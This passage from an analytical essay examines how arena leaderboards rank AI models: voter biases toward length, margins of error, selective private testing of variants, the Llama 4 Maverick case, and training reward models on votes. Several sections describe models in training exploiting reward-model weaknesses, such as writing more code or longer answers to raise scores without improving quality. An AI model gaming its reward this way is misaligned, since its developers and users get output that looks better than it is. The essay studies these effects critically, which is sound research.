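This list omits coding, one of the 2024 categories. The OCR definition also now sounds narrower, since the user must be asking for information from the text. LMArena published the definitions without comparing the new rankings or reporting how accurate the labels were, so the 2024 figures remain the most detailed comparison.

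Some battles did not belong in the vision arena. After Google's image generator nano-banana became popular in August 2025, people began asking vision models to make pictures, even though image output was switched off. In September, Arena added a filter to remove these requests. In March 2026, it also opened a separate leaderboard for questions about PDF files.

By 13 March 2026 the vision leaderboard had 694,202 votes on 102 models (Arena, 2026), about 23 times as many votes as Chou and colleagues analysed. That many votes would be enough to settle the question about humour, but there seem to be no newer style coefficients by task.

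### What the voter can see

An image makes some errors easy to catch. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the user uploads a sudoku grid and asks for the first row as text, with 0 for each empty cell. GPT-4V gave the five digits in order but put all four zeros at the end. LLaVA returned twelve digits for a row of nine cells, and Gemini Pro Vision invented numbers for the empty cells. Anyone can spot these mistakes by looking at the grid, without knowing how to solve a sudoku.

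Homework is different because the picture contains the question but usually not the answer. A voter can see that a model has misread a 3 as an 8, but otherwise can check the answer no more easily than someone voting on math in text chat. Still, 31% of homework votes were "both bad", the highest share of any task. Many of these voters evidently noticed something wrong, either because they knew the answer or because the models had misread the page.

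On identification questions, such as who is in a photo or where someone took it, each additional standard deviation in the number of named entities added 0.25 to an answer's log-odds of winning, compared with 0.13 overall. That difference could be chance, because there were only about 1,800 such battles. If it is real, the preference is sensible as long as the names are right. But the measure counts a wrong name the same as a right one, and a user who had to ask may not be able to tell which is which.

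Captions are probably the easiest answers for voters to check, since every claim in them should be about something visible. Yet the length coefficient is highest for captions, so visible evidence doesn't seem to be enough to make people resist style. Chou and colleagues suggest that both models usually describe the main subject correctly, so voters choose between them on style. Only 11% of votes were "both bad", which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with voters overlooking errors.

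Some of the preference for length is reasonable, since a caption that mentions the dog, the bicycle and the shop sign is better than one that mentions only the dog. But voters have to check each detail against the picture, and they may miss an object in a fluent paragraph that isn't in the image.

### Longer captions and invented details

That risk grows with caption length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that as a caption gets longer, the model relies more on its own text and less on the image, and that longer captions contain more invented details. Voters who prefer long captions could therefore be favouring the ones with more errors.

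Whether it does so in practice depends on how well voters check. *MONET* (2026), which introduces a large collection of captioned images, describes a test in which paid annotators in the Philippines compared captions for 5,000 images on accuracy, invented content and specificity. Their instructions were to be especially careful with longer captions, which "may sound detailed but include fabricated content". The longer captions, from Gemini and InternVL3-8B, still scored higher than the original captions and those from Florence-2-Large, a smaller model.

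The long captions may have contained more correct detail, and specificity was one of the things the annotators had to judge, so this doesn't show that the captions fooled them. Counting the false statements in the winning and losing captions would have helped to tell. The scores also left out every vote for "neither", including any from annotators who rejected both captions as inaccurate.

Longer answers don't always win, either. In *RubiCap* (2026), expert annotators compared captions from five sources without knowing the source of each. They preferred captions from a 7-billion-parameter model trained for captioning to those from general models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They complained that the 32-billion model's long captions, full of nested bullet points, were hard to read as descriptions. These were recruited experts with many captions to read, so ordinary visitors may be more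 or less patient with bullet points.

An automatic accuracy score wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. *Brevity* points out that the standard measure of invented objects in captions can be gamed by changing the captions' length, because a short caption makes fewer false claims but leaves more out. *CapArena* (2025), which used more than 6,000 caption battles with what it describes as high-quality human votes, found that some automatic measures agreed fairly well with people on individual captions but ranked the models inconsistently, because their errors consistently favoured some models over others. Votes could have the same problem, since collecting more of them averages out careless mistakes but not a preference for length that most voters share.

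### Agreement with experts

No study seems to have checked answers from a vision arena against an answer key, as Jung and colleagues did for math. Chou and colleagues say their data measures preference, not factual accuracy. The closest substitute is to see whether experts choose the same answers as voters.

In *VisionArena*, three PhD students acting as experts gave their own preferences on 100 battles. The original users agreed with the experts 72% of the time when ties were left out, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (77%). The gap was wider for web pages, where users agreed with experts 77.4% of the time and experts agreed with each other 91.3% of the time, perhaps because it is easier to agree on whether a button works than on which explanation of a meme is better.

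Lu and colleagues report 72.5% agreement between users and two experts on 100 samples, which looks like the same result but probably isn't. They also report a kappa of 0.59. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so if c is the agreement expected from chance alone,

(0.725 − c)/(1 − c) = 0.59, which gives c ≈ 0.33.

With only two options, c would be about one half. One third is the value to expect if ties counted as a third option, so the fair comparison is with *VisionArena*'s figure including ties, which is only 56%. The difference is probably more than chance, even with 100 samples each. One possible reason is that answers averaged 109 tokens in WildVision and 394 in *VisionArena*'s battles, and two short answers are easier to compare with a picture than two long ones.

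## How many votes does a narrow leaderboard need, and can it be gamed?

A model needs about 5,000 votes before its score is accurate to within 10 points. With 500 votes, the margin is about 30 points. In many narrow categories, a model gets closer to 500 votes than 5,000, which makes it easier to come first by luck, or by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. There is much less evidence on whether narrow leaderboards are also easier to win by tuning a model to voters' tastes.

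### The margin on a score

Suppose two equally good models meet n times and every vote names a winner. Each should win half the votes, but chance will usually favour one of them slightly. The standard error, which is the typical size of this random error, is 0.5/√n for the share of wins. Near an even match, multiplying by 4 converts it to log-odds, and multiplying again by 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) converts it to Arena points. The result is 347/√n, and a 95% margin is 1.96 times as wide:

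margin ≈ 681/√n points

This gives ±10 points with 5,000 votes and ±30 with 500. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes, so close contests are expensive to settle. The last column below gives the number of direct votes at which the margin is as small as the gap between the models:

| Gap in points | Stronger model wins | Direct votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
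| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

Even with that many votes, there is only about a 50% chance of detecting the gap. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many.

On a real leaderboard a model's votes come from battles with many opponents, but the rule still works fairly well. On LMArena's web development leaderboard of 29 December 2025, the top model had 4,564 votes and a margin of ±11, where the formula gives ±10. The runner-up had 1,647 votes and a margin of ±17, which matches the formula. For the models with the most votes, the formula gives margins that are too small. One Google model had 9,824 votes and a margin of ±9, where the formula gives ±7, probably because its opponents' scores were uncertain too. The square-root rule also fits a table of Arena scores for Meta's models that AITNTNews (2025) reproduced, in which 222 votes gave ±40, about 1,300 gave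 ±17 and about 3,500 gave ±10.

Extra votes soon do little to narrow a model's margin of error. On LMArena's leaderboard of 11 December, the top web development model had 2,993 votes and a margin of ±13. By 29 December it had gained another 1,571 votes, which narrowed the margin by only two points, to ±11. Halving that margin would take about 18,000 votes in total.

The gap between two models has a wider margin of error than either score. For the top two it was about √(11² + 17²) ≈ 20 points, and the leader was 32 points ahead, so its first place was secure. Lower down, the order was mostly undecided. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which gives the best and worst positions consistent with those margins. Three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models held places 7 to 12, with nine points between 7th and 12th, and all six had a spread from 7th to 13th.

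### What a filter costs

A filter discards most of the votes. If a model has 5,000 votes in the text arena and they follow the mix of prompts LMArena found in 2025, its category scores have these margins, even before any labelling errors:

| Category | Share of prompts | Votes left | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37% | 1,850 | ±16 |
| Coding | 26% | 1,300 | ±19 |
| Long queries | 13% | 650 | ±27 |
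| Math | 7% | 350 | ±36 |
| Expert prompts | 5.5% | 275 | ±41 |

To get a margin of ±10 in math, the model would need about 66,000 votes overall.

A narrow category can partly make up for this if its votes separate the models better. In LMArena's comparison of the top 30 models, scores were 1.5 times as spread out on expert prompts as overall. If every gap widens in that proportion, separating a given pair takes 1.5² = 2.25 times fewer votes. But only one in 18 prompts is an expert prompt, so the expert filter still leaves about an eighth (2.25/18) of the information for ranking these models. Someone who needs a model for expert work may still reasonably prefer the less precise expert ranking, since the overall ranking may not measure what they need.

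### Many categories, many winners

With enough categories, an ordinary model has a good chance of coming first somewhere. The seven text categories described earlier, the expert leaderboard and the eight occupational ones make 16. If ten models are equally good at everything and the 16 rankings are independent, a given model tops at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81.

The categories share votes, so the real figure is lower, but the developer can still wait for the results and advertise whichever category its model won. The lead may also look respectable, since with 500 votes per model, the top scorer among ten equally good models finishes, by luck, about 8 points ahead of the runner-up on average.

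Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, 16 independent tests have a 56% chance of at least one such error. Bringing that chance back down to 5% requires margins of error about 1.5 times as wide, and making up the lost precision takes 2.3 times as many votes.

Arena's rank spread is stricter than an ordinary test because it separates two models only if their intervals don't overlap. If both models have the same margin of error, this rule wrongly separates two equal models about 0.6% of the time. Across 16 categories, the chance of at least one such error is about 9%. Readers who look only at the rank don't get this protection.

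Arena used to give each model the best rank its margin of error allowed, so models could share a place, and those with few votes could rank higher because their margins were wide. Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”* reproduces a leaderboard from April 2025 on which Gemini 2.5 Flash was joint second with ChatGPT-4o-latest, despite scoring 15 points less (1,392 against 1,407). Flash had only 3,325 votes, and the top of its interval was 1,402, just above ChatGPT's lower limit of 1,401. With the same score and a margin of ±6, Flash would have ranked fourth. Under that rule, a model could be joint first in a small category mainly because it had few votes.

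Some differences between categories are real rather than luck. Neuhof and Benjamini's *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* found that model rankings varied substantially between subjects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. MMLU has an answer key, so voters' tastes can't explain the variation. It is hard to discard the noise without also discarding the real differences.

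### Borrowing votes from other prompts

One solution is to combine a category's votes with evidence from elsewhere. Suppose a model scores 30 points higher in math than overall, based on 500 math votes, which have a standard error of 15.5 points. Suppose also that models' true math scores typically differ from their overall scores by 15 points (an invented figure), and that the overall score is known precisely. The best estimate then keeps a share of the 30 points equal to

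15²/(15² + 15.5²) ≈ 0.48,

or about 14 points. The margin falls from ±30 to about ±21, which would otherwise take twice as many votes. The cost is that this method understates real specialists. It would have pulled minimax-m1, the math specialist in Jung and colleagues' study, back towards the middle until it had enough math votes. Avelar Menendez and colleagues borrowed votes in another way, by estimating an effect for each label from all the battles at once.

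Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that members of the Arena team published in 2025, does without categories. It trains a language model to take a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry strength for every ranked model, with the strengths fitted to predict the recorded votes. Votes on one algebra problem can then inform the ranking for another that nobody has voted on, and combining the predictions for a user's own prompts gives a leaderboard for that user. How much this helps depends on whether models' strengths are similar on the prompts that the language model treats alike. A prompt unlike anything in the voting data still gets a full ranking, but that ranking is mostly extrapolation. Because the method is trained to predict votes, it also reproduces any preference voters have for style.

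### Choosing the best of ten

More votes reduce the effect of chance on a model's score, but developers can also exploit chance. Arena lets them test unreleased models under code names, so a developer can enter ten variants of a model and release the one with the highest score.

Even if ten variants are equally good, their scores differ by chance, and the highest is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. This makes the winner's score about 8 points too high with 5,000 votes per variant and 24 points too high with 500. A math filter would keep only 350 of 5,000 votes, so if the developer chooses by math score, the winner's math score is 29 points too high.

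Fresh votes remove this error, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to new battles. But the variants usually aren't equal. If one really appeals more to voters, whether for better answers or a friendlier tone, the developer keeps that advantage no matter how many votes follow.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to find out how much private testing went on. Their data covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this.

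"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main arena, but none from academic labs, in battles collected between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Private testing was common by then. When LMArena marked its first 3 million votes in 2025, it reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

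Singh and colleagues also ran their own test, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain their 17-point gap. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* made this objection. It is correct, but a developer who may publish the higher of two equally uncertain scores still gains from chance.

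The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues reported a simulation in which testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere in the paper they gave a rise of about 50 points for 20 variants. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the first requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second requires about 27. LMArena replied that the variance in the simulation was arbitrary, and put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The calculation for equal variants gives 14 points, so LMArena's estimate of the luck involved is reasonable. But that estimate leaves out the lasting gain from choosing the variant that voters like best. LMArena regards this gain as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. The Decoder quoted LMArena as saying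 that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

#### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Ten times as many votes make a score's margin of error about three times narrower, so unequal sampling matters most in small categories, where a rarely shown model may never get a usable score.

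Developers also see the prompts sent to their models. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of the prompts when they had one variant in the arena and 19.4% when they had three. Private variants therefore give developers more data to train on, as well as more chances of a high score.

LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. Most of this dispute is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other open-weight models, which together make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

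#### What Arena changed

In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants and to mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had practically stopped appearing in battles, while LMArena had officially listed only 47 as retired. LMArena also promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

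Arena's policy, published on 30 April 2026, is stricter in one respect, because any model tested anonymously before release keeps a preliminary score until it has enough fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many are enough, or whether the old votes still count. If they do, the score will still partly reflect luck in those votes. For a winner chosen from ten equally strong variants with 1,000 votes each, the average error would fall from 17 points to about 6 after another 2,000 votes.

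Arena's policy still lets developers test multiple variants and withdraw them, and Arena reports the results of private tests only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, suggesting a maximum of three at a time. Arena requires only 1,000 votes to list a score, and with that many votes the margin of error is about ±22 points. On the December web development leaderboard, a 17-point bonus would have brought the 13th-place model almost level with the 7th.

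### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case involved tuning as well as selection. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second place on Arena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that place belonged to an "experimental chat version", which gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. The version Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

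In an interview that Willison quoted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that would rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. The 30-place gap somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two, because many models had similar scores, but the difference was still large.

Style control accounted for only a small part of it. With length and formatting held fixed, the experimental model fell from second to fifth, still far above 32nd. The rest more likely came from features that style control didn't measure, such as tone and emojis, than from more useful answers, since the model dropped again when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added those features to the regression.

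Narrowing by task doesn't seem to have exposed the tuning either. When LMArena announced the experimental model's score on X, it listed the model as joint first on hard prompts, coding, math and creative writing. This is the most direct evidence on whether category filters resist tuning, and it is discouraging. A friendly model doesn't automatically win in every category, as LMSYS had found with Llama 3 on math and coding. But the joint first places came from the old ranking rule, which favoured models with few votes. Category scores and margins for both versions of Maverick would make the evidence more convincing.

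### Is a narrow leaderboard easier to optimise for?

A narrow leaderboard is clearly easier to game in some ways. Testing several variants of a model and picking the highest-scoring one inflates the score more when each variant has fewer votes. Dishonest voters also need fewer false votes. To raise an average model by 20 points, they would have to add about 305 false wins if the model had 5,000 real votes, but only about 31 if it had 500. They would need to recognise the anonymous model from its answers, which is probably easier in an arena with fewer models.

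A single trick can also help in more battles when an arena covers a narrow range of requests. For example, a developer could train a model to use one attractive page template, which would help in most web development battles but not with limericks or tax questions.

However, an attractive template won't win votes for a page that stays blank, so a developer competing in a web arena must first make the pages work, at least in the ways voters test. A category filter adds no such requirement, and whatever wins votes in general chat can win them there too.

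Nobody seems to have tested whether narrow leaderboards are easier or harder to game than broad ones by tuning a model for each, then comparing the votes the models gain with their results on independent tests. Meta tested 16 private variants on the vision leaderboard, which shows that developers test heavily on specialised leaderboards too, but not how much it helps them.

A high place on a narrow leaderboard can also mislead without any gaming. In January 2025, Mistral's coding model Codestral 25.01 came joint first on Copilot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model. Willison noted that it scored only 11% on Aider's polyglot benchmark, in which models solve programming exercises in several languages, against 48% for DeepSeek V3 and 62% for OpenAI's o1. Codestral may have been good at completing code as a programmer types but poor at solving whole exercises, which is a different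 task. The Copilot Arena votes could therefore have been useful for choosing a completion tool but misleading for choosing a model to solve whole problems.

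## Does training on task-specific preference data give better models?

No published experiment seems to answer this directly. Such an experiment would train the same model once on votes from a single task and once on an equal number of votes from mixed tasks, then compare how often each version answers correctly. Published work shows fairly well that training on arena data can make a model more popular by an arena's own standards. The evidence on correctness is indirect, and it looks better for math than for code.

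### Chats, votes and choosing a version

A laboratory can use an arena in three ways, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. It can train a model to imitate the answers in the chats, which requires no votes. It can finish several versions of a model and let voters pick the one to release, as a developer with many private variants can do, but the votes don't change any of the versions. It can also train a reward model on the votes and use that to train another model. This is the only one of the three uses in which a model learns from the votes what a good answer looks like.

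Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the chats from their vision arena dataset and compared it with the same base model trained on LLaVA-Instruct-158K, an older dataset. The model trained on arena chats scored 17 points higher on MMMU, a benchmark of image questions with fixed answers, and 46 points higher on WildVision's benchmark, which uses an AI judge to approximate human preference.

The chats carry no preference labels, so these large gains aren't evidence about votes. The gains more likely came from the answers and the questions. Leading commercial models wrote some of the answers, and the chats often involved homework and diagrams, which resemble exam questions more than caption requests do. The comparison does suggest that real users' questions make good training material.

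Singh and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on arena data in general. When they raised the share of arena data in the training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set of hard prompts from the arena judged by a language model. If both win rates are against the same opponent, the increase is equivalent to about 200 points of Arena score, a very large gain.

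Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that developers with more arena data can overfit to the arena. But a model trained on the kind of prompt it will later face should also get better at such prompts, which is what a laboratory wants when it trains on coding data. ArenaHard can't distinguish between these two explanations because its prompts come from the same source as the training data and its judge has no answer key. The experiment also varied the share of arena data as a whole, so it doesn't show whether data from one category would have done better.

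### Nine reward models put to the vote

To find out what makes a reward model useful, one has to train models with several of them and see how the results compare. This is expensive, and Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, are among the few who have done it with real voters. They wanted a cheap test, which they called Preference Proxy Evaluations, that would predict the outcome without the training. To check it, they took nine existing reward models and did the following:

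1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 7,000 came from arena battles and the rest from two benchmarks, one of them in math.
2. Each reward model scored the answers. Its favourite became the "chosen" answer for that prompt, and an answer drawn at random from the ranking became the "rejected" one.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the Llama model on each reward model's choices, using direct preference optimisation. This method makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, without a separate stage in which the model writes new answers and a reward model scores them.
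4. They entered the nine trained models in Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unaltered Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes.

The results depended a good deal on the reward model. Training with the best of the nine, Athene-RM-70B, produced a model that scored 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original model. With that 38-point lead, it would win about 55% of battles against the original. Training with four of the others produced models that scored slightly below the original, though by less than the margin of error.

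Frick and colleagues also measured how often each reward model agreed with voters on 16,038 other arena battles, leaving out ties, and they did this separately for several categories. If votes on hard or technical prompts are more informative, then agreement with those votes should predict the results of training better than agreement with votes in general. From the published tables, the correlations with the trained models' scores work out as follows:

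| Reward model's agreement with votes on | Correlation with score after training |
|---|---|
| Coding prompts | 0.79 |
| Hard prompts | 0.75 |
| All prompts | 0.71 |
| Easy prompts | 0.65 |
| Instruction-following prompts | 0.64 |
| Math prompts | 0.57 |

Votes on hard prompts and coding prompts predicted the outcome slightly better than votes overall, and votes on math prompts predicted it somewhat worse. But these results cover only nine models. With so few, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.93, so we can't tell from the table which category predicts the outcome best.

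The table also judges each trained model by its overall Arena score, but a reward model that is good at math might well produce a model that is better at math and no more popular in general. Ranking the trained models by their math votes would be a fairer test. However, each model had only about 2,000 battles. If 16% of them were on math, as in the 16,038 battles, the margin on a math score would be about ±38 points, and the best and worst trained models were only 44 points apart.

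One of the paper's findings counts against narrow training. A reward model's agreement with voters in its weakest categories predicted the outcome at least as well as its average agreement did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is inaccurate. If so, a reward model trained only on coding votes could harm the model being trained if the prompts include anything else. The sample of nine is again too small to confirm this, but the mechanism is plausible.

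*RewardEval*, a later benchmark that tests reward models on several skills with newly collected prompts, reports that accuracy on its questions correlates highly with a reward model's usefulness, both for picking the best of several answers and for training. This supports the general approach by making it more credible that accuracy matters, but the benchmark doesn't compare the votes of one category with those of another.

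### Coding votes against unit tests

The same nine reward models allow a more direct comparison between votes and correctness. Frick and colleagues also gave reward models and AI judges pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong. For code, the answers were short Python programs from a benchmark called MBPP-Plus, and unit tests decided which were right. For math, they came from a benchmark with an answer key. A guess would be right half the time in every column of this table:

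| Judge | Agrees with coding votes | Picks the correct program | Agrees with math votes | Picks the correct math answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 67% | 68% | 69% | 79% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 64% | 44% | 62% | 73% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 60% | 74% | 59% | 68% |
| Whichever answer is longer | 61% | 31% | 57% | 50% |

OffsetBias was the best of the reward models at picking correct programs, but it agreed with coding voters less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer. InternLM2-7B agreed with the voters fairly well but picked the correct program less often than random guessing would.

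Across all 16 reward models, AI judges and baselines with published results on both measures, agreement with coding votes had a correlation of only 0.07 with picking correct programs. Agreement with math votes had a correlation of 0.71 with picking correct answers. This suggests that improving a reward model's agreement with math voters will also tend to make it better at recognising correct answers, but improving its agreement with coding voters may not.

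The contrast has other possible explanations. Coding prompts in the arena include questions about whole websites and unfamiliar error messages, which have little in common with a ten-line Python exercise, whereas a math problem in the arena may look much like one in a benchmark. The voters also compared answers from different models, while the benchmark pairs came from the same model. And 16 judges is a small sample, especially since some are the same language model with different instructions. Still, the result is consistent with chat voters rarely running the code.

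The bottom row is the most worrying. Voters on coding prompts preferred the longer answer 61% of the time, but when the same model wrote two programs for an exercise and only one passed the tests, the longer program was correct just 31% of the time. A reward model trained on coding votes can therefore learn to prefer longer answers and, in pairs like these, usually choose the wrong program.

Narrowing by category doesn't remove the preference for longer answers either. The longer answer won 59.7% of decided battles on hard prompts and 59.2% on easy ones. These are raw rates, so part of the advantage comes from strong models that happen to write more. But a reward model trained on raw votes would learn from the same pattern, so training only on hard prompts would reward length about as much as training only on easy ones.

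Training also makes a reward model's mistakes matter more. Frick and colleagues had each reward model pick the best answer from increasingly large sets, up to 32 answers. With a perfect judge, extra candidates can only help, because they raise the chance that at least one is correct. But on the programming benchmark, many of the reward models began to choose worse programs as the number of candidates grew, because each additional candidate was another chance to find an answer that the reward model overrated.

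### How much can one vote teach?

Math votes look better than coding votes in this comparison, but a vote is still a weak signal next to an answer key. In Jung and colleagues' math battles with exactly one correct answer, voters picked it 74% of the time. If the mistakes are random, the number of votes needed to match a given number of verified labels is roughly

1/(2 × 0.74 − 1)² ≈ 4.3

per label. Four or five votes then do the work of one check, which is tolerable for an arena that collects millions of them.

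However, most votes on math problems don't bear on correctness. In about 365 of Jung and colleagues' 2,143 marked battles, the voter chose the only correct answer. In about 800, both answers were correct and the voter picked a winner. In about 130, only one answer was correct and the voter didn't choose it. So of these roughly 1,300 votes, at most 28% could train a reward model to prefer correct answers, and about 60% could train it only on which of two correct answers people like more.

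Those other votes may be useful, since a clear solution is better than a muddled one, but length and layout also influence them the most. An automatic check avoids this because it gives two correct answers the same reward, so the model gains nothing by making one look nicer. It can also mark new answers throughout training, on problems no voter has seen, without losing accuracy. A reward model can mark new answers too, but its accuracy may fall as the model being trained learns to write answers unlike those in the voting data.

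When most voters share a taste, collecting more votes only makes the reward model learn it more precisely. A reward model trained on search votes would learn to reward irrelevant citations.

Automatic checks can still reward the wrong thing. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each program became no more correct overall. Good tests also take work to write, and many requests, such as making a bakery's home page look inviting, can't be checked with a unit test.

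### Training on web development votes

Chi and colleagues came closest to testing task-specific votes by training reward models only on votes about web development. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, to predict the winner in 20,160 vote pairs from Code Arena, all older than the votes they used for testing. One reward model saw only the code of each site, and another saw only a recording of an AI agent using the site.

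The two predicted later votes about equally well, at 69.7% for the code and 69.0% for the recordings. The researchers then used each of them as the reward in reinforcement learning. A copy of Qwen-3.5-9B built sites for 14,000 prompts, and its training made high-scoring sites more likely. (They left out games, and to save money they replaced the careful AI agent with a program that clicked and typed at random.)

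The same votes produced models that behaved quite differently. The model trained with recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the one trained on code alone, and 88.5% of its sites built successfully, compared with 81.3%. A reward model that scores code can learn that winning sites tend to have more of it, and the model in training can then raise its score by adding code without improving the site. This shortcut isn't available if the reward model is given only recordings of the page, though it could presumably learn visual shortcuts.

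Code Arena's voters judged the page, so a reward model given only the code has to infer what they were reacting to. How well task-specific votes work as training data may depend more on whether the reward model is given what the voters saw than on how narrowly the votes are selected. The same reasoning suggests that training a reward model on image votes without the images would be a mistake.

Chi and colleagues compared the model trained with recordings to the untrained one on 600 new requests. Among sites that loaded, the trained model's win rate was 6.7 percentage points higher. They equate this to more than 50 points on Arena's leaderboard, though the usual conversion formula gives 47. The judge was an AI system that Arena has calibrated to its leaderboard, so the result is a prediction of what voters would prefer. It is good evidence that votes on one task can train a model to do better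 at that task by the voters' standards. The comparison can't show that narrow votes beat mixed ones, because it didn't include a version trained on mixed votes.

The experiment also needed an automatic check for broken sites. Chi and colleagues had filtered out sites that failed to build, so their reward models had no examples from which to learn to score such failures low. They therefore added a penalty for any site that didn't build or display. Filtering out faulty outputs to make votes better evidence can thus make the votes worse training data, unless something else teaches the model to avoid those faults.

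The penalty would not have been enough without the votes. The researchers trained another version with a reward only for building successfully, and its sites scored worse on both reward models. This is unsurprising, since a page containing only a heading can earn that reward. In practice, it is probably best to use checks for whatever they can test and votes for the rest.

Checks that use a program as a user would can test more than whether it builds. In a separate experiment on games, Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna repair faults that users had complained about and judge its own repairs, over five rounds. It fixed 55.4% of the faults when it could only read the code and 75.5% when it could also play the game, as judged by a stronger model. The experiment involved no votes or training, so it shows only that such feedback can improve a finished program. The same feedback could in principle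 serve as a reward in training.

### Telling a judge what coders prefer

A team with only a few hundred votes, too few to train a reward model, can still describe in words what the voters seem to want. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) did this for code in *CriterAlign*, using votes from BigCodeArena. They set aside 20% of the data and had an AI judge predict those votes and give its reasons. A language model then generated a likely reason for each person's vote. Another model compared the two sets of reasons, identified what the judge tended to overlook or overrate, and condensed this into short written guidance, some general and some specific to a category of coding task.

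The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, received no further training. It was given the guidance and a list of criteria for each request, and it compared the two programs on one criterion at a time. It discarded any comparison whose result changed when the order of the programs was reversed. Its accuracy on the remaining votes rose from 60.4% to 66.3%, with ties counted as a third possible outcome.

The 5.9-point gain is useful for so few votes. If the benchmark contains all of BigCodeArena's 4,731 filtered votes, the guidance came from about 950 of them, and the improvement on the rest is far larger than chance would produce. But the gain comes from the whole method, including the criteria and the swapping, so the category guidance accounts for only part of it.

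Also, the gain is in how often the judge agrees with voters. If people who vote on web pages like bright colours more than the judge does, guidance that mentions bright colours will raise the judge's accuracy. This doesn't show whether the guidance also helps the judge spot broken programs, which could be tested with the same judge and a set of unit tests.

### AutoEval: votes from a reward model

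Arena now uses reward models in its own rankings. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before people have cast enough votes. According to Arena, the process has four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from recent battles, with the answer that one of the models gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. A reward model, trained on millions of votes, scores both answers. The difference between the scores becomes a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for the other.
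4. Arena's usual regression combines these artificial votes with people's votes on the other models.

This takes less than an hour, and the site labels the score "AutoEval" until there are enough human votes to confirm it. Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released after that. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval matched the voters' preference in over 90% of cases where the gap was larger than 10 points, and in every case where it was larger than 15.

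If the 0.98 is Spearman's correlation and the list has 40 models, AutoEval would typically place a model about two places from its rank in the human votes. That is impressive for a system that had seen no votes on any of these models. It also means that AutoEval reproduces the voters' preferences, including any mistakes they make. The comparison used only human votes, and models' scores from those votes are only weakly related to their factual accuracy.

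AutoEval is attractive for narrow categories because Arena can choose the prompts. A new model collects few math votes at first, but a reward model can judge as many math answers as Arena generates. This would remove most of the random error from a small category's ranking. It wouldn't remove any systematic difference between the reward model's judgments and those of the people who vote on math, and a test of the overall ranking might not reveal that difference.

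#### Ranking models is easier than training them

A high correlation between rankings is also a poor guide to how well a reward model would work for training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 models in nearly the same order as voters did, with a correlation of 0.95, the highest of the nine reward models. But it agreed with individual votes least often, at 57%, and the model trained on its choices ended up five points below the untrained original. InternLM2-7B ranked the 20 models much less accurately (0.76), yet the model trained on its choices gained 26 points. Across all nine, Frick and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a reward model ranked other models and how well training with it turned out.

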